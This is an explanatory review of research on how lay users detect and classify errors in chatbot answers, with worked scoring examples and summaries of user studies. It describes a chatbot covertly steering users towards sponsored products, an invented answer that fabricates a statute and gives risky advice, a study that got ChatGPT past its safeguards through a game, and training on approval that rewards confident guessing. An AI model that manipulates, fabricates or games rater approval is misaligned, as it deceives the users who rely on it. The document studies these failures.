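# How well lay users diagnose what went wrong in AI outputs

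## What a correct diagnosis requires

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write fluent replies. These replies can go wrong in different ways. One may contain an invented court case, while another may garble a document the user supplied. Researchers study such errors with written definitions and time to look things up. A lay user, meaning someone without training in evaluating AI or expertise in the subject of the answer, usually has only the reply and what they already know.

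A lay user can be right about whether an output contains an error (detection) and about what kind of error it is (diagnosis). Researchers who build automatic error-finders make a similar distinction. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how different tests define and score AI errors, splits the task into whether an error occurs, where it is and what type it is. A reader who looks at a false legal citation and thinks "that can't be right" has detected an error. If the reader then concludes that the AI misread their paperwork, when the cited statute never existed, the diagnosis is wrong, and a developer who acts on it will look for the fault in the wrong place.

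*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice covert advertising and can identify what was promoted. Participants chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot, which in one condition had instructions to push a randomly chosen fifth of the catalogue. When asked afterwards whether they had perceived any bias or steering, 22.3% said they had, and 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two (0.223 × 0.801) gives an overall score of 17.9%, so most of the loss came from people who noticed nothing. The experiment only partly tests diagnosis, because naming the promoted book is closer to saying where the problem lies than what kind of problem it is. Asking about bias or steering also hinted to participants that there was some.

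A failure in an AI output can go through five steps before it is recorded in statistics. The user notices that something is wrong, identifies the type of problem, decides to report it, and chooses a category if there is a form. Someone then checks the report against a reference label, which is the judgement treated as correct for scoring. A report here is any explicit signal that an output is bad, from a thumbs-down to a written complaint. If the user gives no overt reaction, the failure is called an invisible failure and is not counted, however serious it was. The order of the steps can vary because users can report a problem before they have diagnosed it. They can give a thumbs-down without a diagnosis, or have to pick one from a compulsory menu when they don't have one. A low count for one type of failure may therefore mean that it is rare, or that users failed to notice, identify, report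 or categorise it correctly.

### What to compare the answer with

In an invented case, a tenant receives a letter from the landlord raising the rent from £900 to £950 a month. The tenant pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a summary and some advice. The answer gives the new rent as £980, cites a "Fair Rent Notices Act 2016", which does not exist, and advises the tenant to change the locks. It also steers the tenant towards a paid dispute service without disclosing that the chatbot's operator wants to promote it.

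The £980 is a *source contradiction*, a statement that conflicts with a text the system was working from. The tenant can catch it by comparing the answer with the letter, which is a few lines up in the same conversation. This takes no knowledge of housing law. It is the only one of the four failures that the tenant can confirm without looking outside the conversation.

The Act is a *fabrication*, something with no basis in the world or in any source. The tenant can't detect it by checking the letter, because a real statute might well be missing from it too. A fake title looks just like a real one, so the tenant has to check the answer against the world by searching a database of legislation or asking somebody who knows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of research on these errors, that language models now produce falsehoods that even specialists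 in medicine and law find hard to spot.

The advice about the locks is *harmful content*, which is output that breaks a norm of safety or respect, whether or not it is true. A tenant who knows that changing the locks can breach a tenancy agreement, or who finds it an alarming response to a £50 increase, will notice the problem. Another tenant will miss it, and rereading the answer won't help, because the answer doesn't state the norm that the advice breaks.

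The steering is *manipulation*, which means influencing a person's beliefs or choices by means that bypass or exploit their judgement. To diagnose it, the tenant would have to compare the answer with an influence on themselves that they may have no access to. They can see the recommendation, but it looks the same as one made on the merits. Checking that the service exists, or even that it is good, would not show whether they were manipulated, because the failure lies in why the recommendation is there and what the tenant does not know about it.

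Manipulation is also the hardest of these terms to define. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often distinguish it from rational persuasion by the target's lack of "full awareness or understanding". That test fits the tenant's case well but fits others badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points to nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people commonly count as manipulation though they are hard to miss. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that hiddenness is too broad a test, since on one reading any unlabelled AI-generated influence would qualify, and that it also leaves out some important cases. So a user who fails to recognise manipulation may have missed the influence entirely, or may have noticed it without thinking of it as manipulation.

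A *self-contradiction* is a pair of statements in one answer or conversation that cannot both be true. The tenant's answer doesn't contain one, but it would if it described the change as "from £900 to £980, an increase of £50". The tenant could then catch the error by arithmetic, without checking the letter. *MedHalu* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of health questions with deliberately faulty answers, includes an answer that blames food allergies on fresh fruit and then recommends a diet of fresh fruit to avoid them.

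Readers can have everything they need to spot a self-contradiction on the screen and still not check for one. Agarwal and colleagues reason that self-contradictions are the easier errors to find. When they asked GPT-4 to find errors in answers to one set of health questions, it scored 0.72 on self-contradictions and 0.65 on factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they had told another model to write those faulty answers, one error type at a time. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) took errors from real conversations and asked six models to name the type. The best score on self-contradictions was 0.22, based on only nine cases. Both studies tested models, so neither shows how lay users would do.

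### Two ways of dividing up hallucinations

Researchers usually call false or unsupported AI output *hallucination*. The word makes a poor diagnosis partly because it covers both fabrication and source contradiction. It does not cover harmful content or manipulation. Zhang and colleagues, for example, list bias as a separate problem and add that hallucinations are not always harmful. To diagnose failures more precisely, experts use taxonomies, which list and define failure types. Two taxonomies dominate the literature.

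The older taxonomy, from Ji, Lee and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), has two categories. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the original article dates it to 2019. An *extrinsic* hallucination is one the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may be true. Zhang and colleagues use three categories. *Input-conflicting* output departs from what the user supplied or asked for, *context-conflicting* output contradicts what the model wrote earlier, and *fact-conflicting* output contradicts established knowledge or cannot be verified against it.

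The tenant's answer fits both schemes fairly easily. The £980 is intrinsic in the older scheme and input-conflicting in the newer one, and the phantom Act is extrinsic and fact-conflicting. But other researchers have borrowed these names and defined them differently. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) defines "context-conflicting" as contradicting information that the user provided, so the £980 could count as context-conflicting instead. Agarwal and colleagues first define "input-conflicting" as deviating from the question, but their instructions to the models acting as judges define it as deviating from the correct answer, a definition that nearly any error would satisfy.

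*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) goes further and redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data. By this definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 and that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but not hallucinating. The distinction may be sensible for developers, who need different remedies for missing knowledge and invention. But it is useless to lay users such as the tenant, who cannot inspect the training data and so cannot make this diagnosis, however careful they are.

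Suppose the chatbot had added an unrequested but correct fact about notice periods that is missing from the landlord's letter. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) sets out two rules for deciding whether an answer is a hallucination. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific claim that is untrue. The rules agree on a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail, and a plainly wrong answer. They differ on a correct answer with a true addition, which is a hallucination under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness.

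Researchers differ on whether a true detail that is missing from the source counts as a hallucination. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a large set of answers that models wrote from supplied passages, labels such details as hallucinations, including a local officer's name, on the reasoning that models often get them wrong. It also marks details that may be true, so that others can apply a different rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) counts details labelled "Supplementary" as faithful, but not those labelled "Not Mentioned".

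*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces disputes over what counts as a hallucination to an unstated choice of reference "world" (the source an output is checked against) and a rule for which reference takes priority when two conflict. In the paper's example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general knowledge questions might not, because it is true. A lay user could defend either judgement, but a study will mark the user right or wrong depending on which researcher wrote the answer key.

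The reference labels can also be wrong. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original RAGTruth labels with a refined set and finds 1,546 cases where they differ. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked no error. In one case they missed, the source reported that 100 people were ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the answer got the arithmetic subtly wrong. Scores against reference labels measure agreement with those labels, so how well they measure correctness depends on the labels' quality. Matching everyday complaints to expert categories involves further choices.

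### Scoring the judgement

*Precision* is the share of reports that are right, and *recall* is the share of real failures that someone reports. Ren and colleagues' data illustrate both, with a small model, Mistral-7B, playing the user. Of 800 question-and-answer pairs, 251 contained a hallucination. The published percentages imply that the model flagged 113 pairs and that 70 of those flags were correct. Its precision was therefore 70/113 = 0.62, and its recall was 70/251 = 0.28. Most of its flags were correct, but it missed nearly three quarters of the hallucinations.

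These figures measure detection. Measuring diagnosis requires a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts failures by their true category and the category users chose. The example below uses invented numbers for 100 users, each of whom reports one genuine failure and picks a category for it.

| True category | Chose fabrication | Chose source contradiction | Chose harmful content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
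| Fabrication | 30 | 18 | 2 | 50 |
| Source contradiction | 12 | 17 | 1 | 30 |
| Harmful content | 3 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 36 | 19 | 100 |

The correct choices are on the diagonal and total 63 (30 + 17 + 16). In 30 of the 37 mistakes (18 + 12), users confused fabrication with source contradiction. These users can therefore tell harm from falsehood but struggle to tell one kind of falsehood from another, which a single score would not show.

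Precision and recall apply to each category separately. For fabrication, recall is 30/50 = 0.60 and precision is 30/45 = 0.67. The *F1 score* is twice their product divided by their sum, or 2 × 0.67 × 0.60 / (0.67 + 0.60) = 0.63. The same formula gives 0.52 for source contradiction and 0.82 for harmful content. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, (0.63 + 0.52 + 0.82) / 3 = 0.66.

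Macro-F1 gives every category equal weight, so a judge who ignores a rare one scores lower. Gemma-3-27B, the best of Ren and colleagues' six models at naming error types, had an F1 of 0.60 on input-conflicting errors, 0.79 on fact-conflicting errors and zero on the nine context-conflicting ones. Its average is 0.70 when each type is weighted by how common it was, but its macro-F1 is only 0.46. Macro-F1 is also low for a judge who gives the same answer every time, even if that judge's accuracy is high. In the full MedHalu collection, 1,539 of 2,077 answers contain a hallucination, so a judge who labels every answer as hallucinated is right 74% of the time. That judge's F1 is 0.85 for the faulty answers and zero for the sound ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.43.

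*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the invented table, the users and the reference label agree on 63 cases in 100. If the users had picked categories at random in the same overall proportions, they would have agreed with the label on 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.36 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.37 of cases. Kappa is the actual improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which here is (0.63 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) = 0.41.

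Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between experts. Valjakka and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between their two annotators, which is strong agreement. They then used the first annotator's labels as the reference for all 900 answers, so anyone who agreed with the second annotator where the two differed would be marked wrong.

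## Noticing that an answer is wrong

The clearest comparison of lay users with experts comes from health. For MedHalu, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 30 laypeople with no background in healthcare and 30 experts with at least an undergraduate degree in medicine or health. They split 500 question-and-answer pairs from MedHalu into ten batches of 50 and gave each batch to three laypeople and three experts. Participants had two hours per batch, or 2.4 minutes per answer, to say whether each answer contained a hallucination and mark the words at fault.

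The questions came from three sets. Medical experts wrote the HealthQA questions, which are short and general ("What are the symptoms of tonsillitis?"). Members of the public sent the LiveQA questions to the US National Library of Medicine. These average 42 words, and some include personal details, such as one from an airport worker who asks when they can return to work without exposing anyone to shingles. MedicationQA consists mostly of short consumer questions about drugs.

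| Question set | Laypeople, accuracy | Laypeople, macro-F1 | Experts, accuracy | Experts, macro-F1 | Always "hallucinated", accuracy | Always "hallucinated", macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | 67% | 0.65 | 81% | 0.79 | 75% | 0.43 |
| LiveQA | 51% | 0.47 | 59% | 0.57 | 71% | 0.42 |
| MedicationQA | 58% | 0.57 | 73% | 0.71 | 74% | 0.43 |

The last two columns show the scores of a hypothetical judge who calls every answer hallucinated, calculated for each set from the full collection. This judge is more accurate than the laypeople on all three sets, and more accurate than the experts on two of them, because roughly three quarters of the answers are hallucinated. The laypeople have a higher macro-F1 than this judge on all three sets, though only slightly higher on LiveQA.

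On HealthQA, the published scores also imply that laypeople erred mostly by accepting hallucinated answers. Their macro-recall was 0.75, which is the average of the share of hallucinated answers they caught (h) and the share of sound answers they accepted (s), so h + s = 1.5. Their accuracy was 0.67, and the set had three hallucinated answers for every sound one, so 0.75h + 0.25s = 0.67. Solving the two equations gives h = 0.59 and s = 0.91, which means laypeople missed about four in ten hallucinated answers and rejected about one in eleven sound ones. The same calculation for experts gives 0.78 and 0.90, so they did better on this set only because they caught more hallucinated answers. On LiveQA, laypeople's macro-recall was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.50.

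Some of the experts' advantage may have come from looking things up. They told the researchers that they used their own knowledge but also checked sites such as the NHS's and WebMD, which are open to anyone. Asking a second chatbot would not have helped the laypeople much at the time, since GPT-4 scored 0.57, 0.52 and 0.55 on the three sets. Newer models may do far better.

MedHalu's labels are questionable. An answer counts as hallucinated if Agarwal and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to write a faulty one, and they cite an average kappa of 0.83 between the experts and these labels to show that GPT-3.5 complied. That figure cannot describe the judgements in the table, because kappa can never be higher than raw agreement, and the experts' best raw agreement with the labels was 81%. Their accuracy and macro-recall imply kappas of about 0.57 on HealthQA, 0.14 on LiveQA and 0.40 on MedicationQA. The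 0.83 may come from a different round of checking, since the paper's ethics statement mentions six medical experts and its methods describe 30.

A kappa of 0.14 means either that the experts could barely detect hallucinations in LiveQA or that many of the dataset's labels are wrong. One of the paper's examples makes the second explanation plausible. The question asks what damage hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken ear drum, and the answer is "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." MedHalu classes this as a hallucination because it fails to answer the question. A layperson who judged it useless but not false would be marked wrong. Bad labels lower everyone's score, so the gap between laypeople and experts is more reliable than either group's score.

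### Everyday questions and newer models

Lay users might do better on topics easier than health, or worse with answers from models newer than GPT-3.5. Mahjabin Nahar of Pennsylvania State University led three experiments that help address both possibilities. For all three, the researchers drew questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and left out polarising topics such as politics and religion. They had a model write a true answer and at least one false answer to each question, and participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

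The earliest of these studies, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3.5 to write minor and major falsehoods. Minor ones added a small invention to a true answer, while major ones were meant to be noticeable. For example, the correct answer to one question was that something is white. The minor version called it pale violet, and the major version called it neon green and added that space agencies had kept this secret. Participants without any aid rated true answers 3.98 on average, minor falsehoods 3.29 and major ones 2.56.

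Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Unaided participants again rated true answers 3.98, but they now rated minor falsehoods 3.66 and major ones 3.01. The gap between true answers and minor falsehoods shrank from 0.69 to 0.32. The results don't show whether it shrank because better models write more convincing falsehoods, since the researchers also changed their instructions to the models, from a game that got ChatGPT past its safeguards to a plain list of rules.

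*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the newest stimuli, which came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026, 599 people saw true answers and answers with one level of falsehood, and most participants also saw refusals. True answers scored about 0.82 points higher than false ones. The gap was 0.72 among people with a strong need for cognitive closure, meaning a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, and 0.93 among those with a weak need for it. These results don't suggest that people have lost the ability to tell true answers from false ones, but the participants were mostly frequent users of AI, and both models have since been superseded.

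A difference between average ratings is a poor measure of how often a person would object to an error. *Fakes of Varying Shades* counts a falsehood as detected if the participant rated it 1 or 2, and unaided participants detected 25% of minor falsehoods and 48% of major ones. The paper sets chance at 40%, because two of the five ratings count as correct, and describes performance as near or below it. That comparison makes participants look worse than they were, because the middle rating meant "unsure" and those who chose it got no credit. The 25% is better read as the share of minor falsehoods that participants were willing to call inaccurate, which is low even without the comparison to chance.

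In all these experiments except some of the later ones below, a model wrote the wrong answers on request. Errors that a model makes without being asked to may differ, for instance by being about topics the reader also knows little about.

### What happens in a reader who misses an error

A reader who misses an error might still register it at some level. If so, an interface could help by encouraging people to act on a vague unease. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, looked for such a reaction with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Their 27 participants, most of them students, looked at a picture for six seconds, read a one-sentence description of it, one word at a time, and then said whether the two matched. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that handles images and text,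 had produced the 120 sentences. Half contained an error the model itself had made about an object, its attributes or the relations between things in the picture.

Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly and caught 86% to 91% of the errors, depending on the type of error. They did far better than the laypeople did on health answers, in large part because they had just seen what each sentence described, the sentences were short, and their only task was to compare the two.

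False words that participants caught produced a stronger brain response than correct words did. The difference appeared within about a tenth of a second and recurred in later periods that neuroscientists associate with fitting a word's meaning to its context and with rechecking. When participants missed an error, their response to the false word did not differ significantly from their response to a correct one in any period or scalp region. Zhu and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell false words from correct ones using the EEG alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best result for caught errors was 0.94 when the classifier had learned from the same person's recordings. For missed errors it was 0.53.

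The paper suggests at one point that people who miss an error "subconsciously register" the conflict anyway. Its evidence is that responses to missed and caught errors did not differ significantly around 400 milliseconds after the word. But responses to missed errors did not differ significantly from responses to correct words either, so the result doesn't show whether people registered the errors they missed. Judging by their accuracy, participants missed only about seven errors each, so the average response to missed errors is noisy, and the study was likely to detect only medium-to-large effects. It found no sign of a strong subconscious response to missed errors, but a weak one remains possible.

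The early timing is also easy to overinterpret, because participants were looking for mismatches. Zhu and colleagues note from earlier reading studies that the word that settles a task tends to produce a larger response whatever the task is, so the signals may partly reflect having found the target. Someone skimming a chatbot's answer for a recipe isn't looking for mismatches.

### Why wrong answers convince

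Participants in *Fakes of Varying Shades* were asked afterwards why they had judged answers to be hallucinated, and 71% pointed to claims that could not be verified. About 58% cited logical errors, and about the same share cited a lack of common sense. People can judge these last two faults from the text alone, without knowing the subject, but some fluent falsehoods have neither, including the made-up statute in the tenant's answer.

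Readers also take confident writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. This sign is unreliable with a language model, even when the model has better information about its chances of being right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader. A model assigns a probability to the answer it picks, but users don't usually see it. Readers form their own estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely the model's probability and the reader's estimate match the model's true accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

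In the experiments, 301 participants saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately included many questions about which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

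Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that opened with low, medium or high certainty. When they matched the wording to the model's internal probability, both gaps narrowed. Matched wording helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas a blanket disclaimer might only make them doubt everything. It works only if the model's probability is informative, and it can't help when the model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer.

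Having any answer available also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

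In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. In the third experiment, which also measured confidence, participants got 28% of the questions right without AI and 10% with it, but their average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines, and the share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1%.

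Financial stakes helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they asked the AI slightly less often, and the share they got right with AI available rose from 10% to 17%. They still almost never declined to answer. In the fourth experiment, the researchers reminded participants of the stakes before every question. With AI available, the stakes raised the share of declined questions from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% for people with the same stakes and no AI.

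This design penalises users for relying on a tool that is usually right, which is sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest one, about a vehicle in the film *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but often answered the others correctly. As models improve, users who trust them will be wrong less often. The experiments show what happens on the questions that AI still gets wrong. Participants had no way to recognise a bad answer about a detail they did not remember, and nothing in the AI's reply gave them reason to doubt it.

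Training may add to the problem. Developers refine chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters can't see an error, they may reward it. The refusal experiment also found that people can prefer an answer they suspect is wrong to a refusal. Participants were about 0.75 points more satisfied with true answers than with false ones, but the published differences imply that they were around 1.5 points more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Nahar and colleagues argue that a model trained on such ratings would learn to guess when it is unsure. Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction only from 1.23 to 1.91 out of five when refusals were rare.

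The feedback in *Fakes of Varying Shades* looks more encouraging. Participants "liked" 71% of true answers, 52% of minor falsehoods and 34% of major ones, and the paper concludes that learning from such reactions could reduce hallucinations. The two results are compatible, because users can prefer a true answer to an invented one and still prefer an invented one to no answer. However, neither experiment trained a model on its ratings. The results give a reason to expect that training on approval would lead to more guessing, but neither experiment tested whether it would also make the guesses more convincing.

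### Warnings and search results

An aid can reduce belief in wrong answers simply by making people suspicious of every answer. To show that it helps them tell true answers from false ones, a study has to include both and check that the gap in belief between them grows. Both earlier experiments led by Nahar did this. The gaps below are differences between the published averages.

| Aid tested | Condition | True answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods | Gap, true to minor | Gap, true to major |
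|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 | 0.69 | 1.42 |
| Warning | Warning shown | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 | 0.87 | 1.70 |
| Search | No results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Search | Three results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 | 1.34 |
| Search | Participant searches | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 | 1.53 |

*Fakes of Varying Shades* tested a warning modelled on ChatGPT's notice: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Of the 419 participants, 212 saw the warning beside every answer and 207 never saw it. Each person rated 18 answers, six of each of three kinds. The warning lowered ratings of false answers but did not change ratings of true ones, so it helped people tell true answers from false ones.

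The improvement was small. Detection rose from 25% to 32% for minor falsehoods and from 48% to 57% for major ones. The published test statistics correspond to a drop of about 0.2 standard deviations for minor falsehoods and 0.3 for major ones. Participants who saw the warning disliked more of the false answers, but they liked and shared them as often as other participants did. They saw the warning in a session that typically lasted about 16 minutes, whereas a regular user sees much the same line every day and may stop reading it.

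In *Catch Me if You Search*, 560 people each rated nine answers. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for the question. People in a third had to run a search themselves, starting from a pre-filled query, and upload a picture of what they found.

Both kinds of search lowered ratings of false answers by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the published averages and spreads. The effect was somewhat larger than the warning's, but the comparison is rough because the falsehoods differed. Searching for themselves also raised people's ratings of true answers, but ready-made results did not. The quality of the results can't explain this difference, because about 91% of them included a correct answer in both groups. The researchers suspect that readers discount evidence that a system produces to support its own claims, but they leave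 this for later work to test.

Although participants had the correct answer in front of them 91% of the time, they still rated minor falsehoods at around 3.4 on average, above the middle of the scale. Having the evidence evidently did not mean they compared it with the answer line by line. Searching may also do harm when the results are poor. The paper cites earlier research on misinformation in which people who searched sometimes ended up worse informed than if they had not.

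Unlike the third group, which had no choice about searching, ordinary users decide whether to check an answer. Developers may not be eager to encourage checking, since helping users find the AI's mistakes made them like it less. People in both search groups gave it an overall rating of about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 in the group without results.

### Explanations and arguments on both sides

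Many chatbots now show some account of how they reached an answer. *Reasoning models* write out many intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they reply, and companies often show users a summary of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether these accounts help people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but mostly not enough to solve the problems.

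The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces are public, and the wrong ones were its own mistakes. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

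| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

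Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures don't support this. *False trust*, in the last column, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest when people saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but it still means that no kind of explanation raised false trust above the starting point. People who read the full trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and accepted far more of the right ones. Measured by the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, traces did as well as two-sided arguments.

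Traces and two-sided arguments seem to work differently. Traces made participants accept more answers, and most of the additional ones were right. Two-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by less, but they were the only aid to lower acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few points. That would be a good reason to prefer them when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose. One-sided arguments are the hardest to recommend because participants who saw them accepted wrong answers more often than in any other condition.

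These results come from a small sample. With 25 participants each judging four answers of each kind, every percentage in the first two columns is based on about 100 judgements and has a standard error of around five points. The standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven points, so chance would often produce a difference as large as the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% with two-sided arguments. The rise from 60.4% to 75.0% with full traces is about twice its standard error, but this overstates the evidence because judgements by the same person are not independent. The main results have no significance tests.

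Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Those who said they could not are the closest to lay users. They judged 46.7% of cases correctly when shown only the answer, 51.2% with an argument for the answer, 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 58.9% with the full trace. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best with no explanation, at 80.0%. These groups are smaller still, but their results fit the idea that explanations matter most to people who have no other way to judge an answer.

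Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind, even though DeepSeek V3 had written them to defend another model's answer. They found full traces, which came from the model that gave the answer, helpful 56.5% of the time. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

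## Telling invention from contradiction of a source

A user who notices a false statement still has to work out whether the chatbot made it up or misreported a text it was working from. For each suspicious statement, the tenant with the rent letter would have to identify the exact claim, find any relevant part of the letter, and decide whether the letter contradicts the claim or doesn't address it. If the letter doesn't address it, the tenant has to look for evidence elsewhere.

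| What the supplied text contains | What an outside check finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Something that conflicts with the claim | Not needed | Source contradiction |
| Nothing on the point | The claim is true | True addition |
| Nothing on the point | The claim is false, or concerns something that does not exist | Fabrication |
| Nothing on the point | No evidence either way | Undecided |

In the tenant's answer, the £980 rent belongs in the first row and the "Fair Rent Notices Act 2016" in the third.

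### Where the procedure breaks down

Picking out the claim can be hard because a sentence can be wrong in more than one way. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, asked people to mark errors in computer-written basketball reports. In one of their examples, a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds. Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, and Solomon Hill had 30 and 6. A reader could mark both numbers as wrong, or only the name. Thomson and Reiter told their annotators to choose the version with the fewest mistakes, but ordinary users have no such rule.

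Readers may not notice a false claim in a long answer. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers go through chatbot answers to medical questions section by section. These participants often missed errors that later reviewers confirmed.

A user can also check an answer against the wrong passage. One answer in Niu and colleagues' RAGTruth collection recommends a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". According to the supplied text, such scans do work best in that range, but a later passage gives 24 to 30 weeks for the best pictures. Someone who stops reading at the first range will think the text supports the answer.

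Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to judge summaries of news articles and pick the sentence in the article that best supported their verdict. Different workers picked matching sentences only 44% of the time. An article may contain several sentences that support the same verdict, so the mismatches aren't necessarily errors.

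A substituted detail is hard to label because it is, in a sense, both absent from the source and in conflict with it. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong month for the rent increase. The tenant searches the letter for that month, doesn't find it, and concludes that the chatbot made it up. But the letter gives a different month, so the correct label is source contradiction. The tenant should check whether the letter gives any month for the increase, rather than whether it mentions the chatbot's month. Researchers can get this wrong too. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) rechecked several older sets of labelled errors and found cases where the labels for misreading and invention seemed to be swapped.

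How people fix an error may indicate its type better than the label they give it. Crowdworkers in the news study tended to delete invented details and replace misread ones. A feedback form could ask whether the user would delete the statement or correct it from the document, although the study did not test this.

True additions cause a different problem. In the same study, one summary said the BBC had denied faking a chase between an iguana and snakes in *Planet Earth II*. The article never named the series, so the worker marked the name as an error and removed it, even though it was correct. Thomson and Reiter would not have marked it, because they count a statement as an error only if it is false in the real world, even when the system had no data to base it on. They think this definition is closer to what users want.

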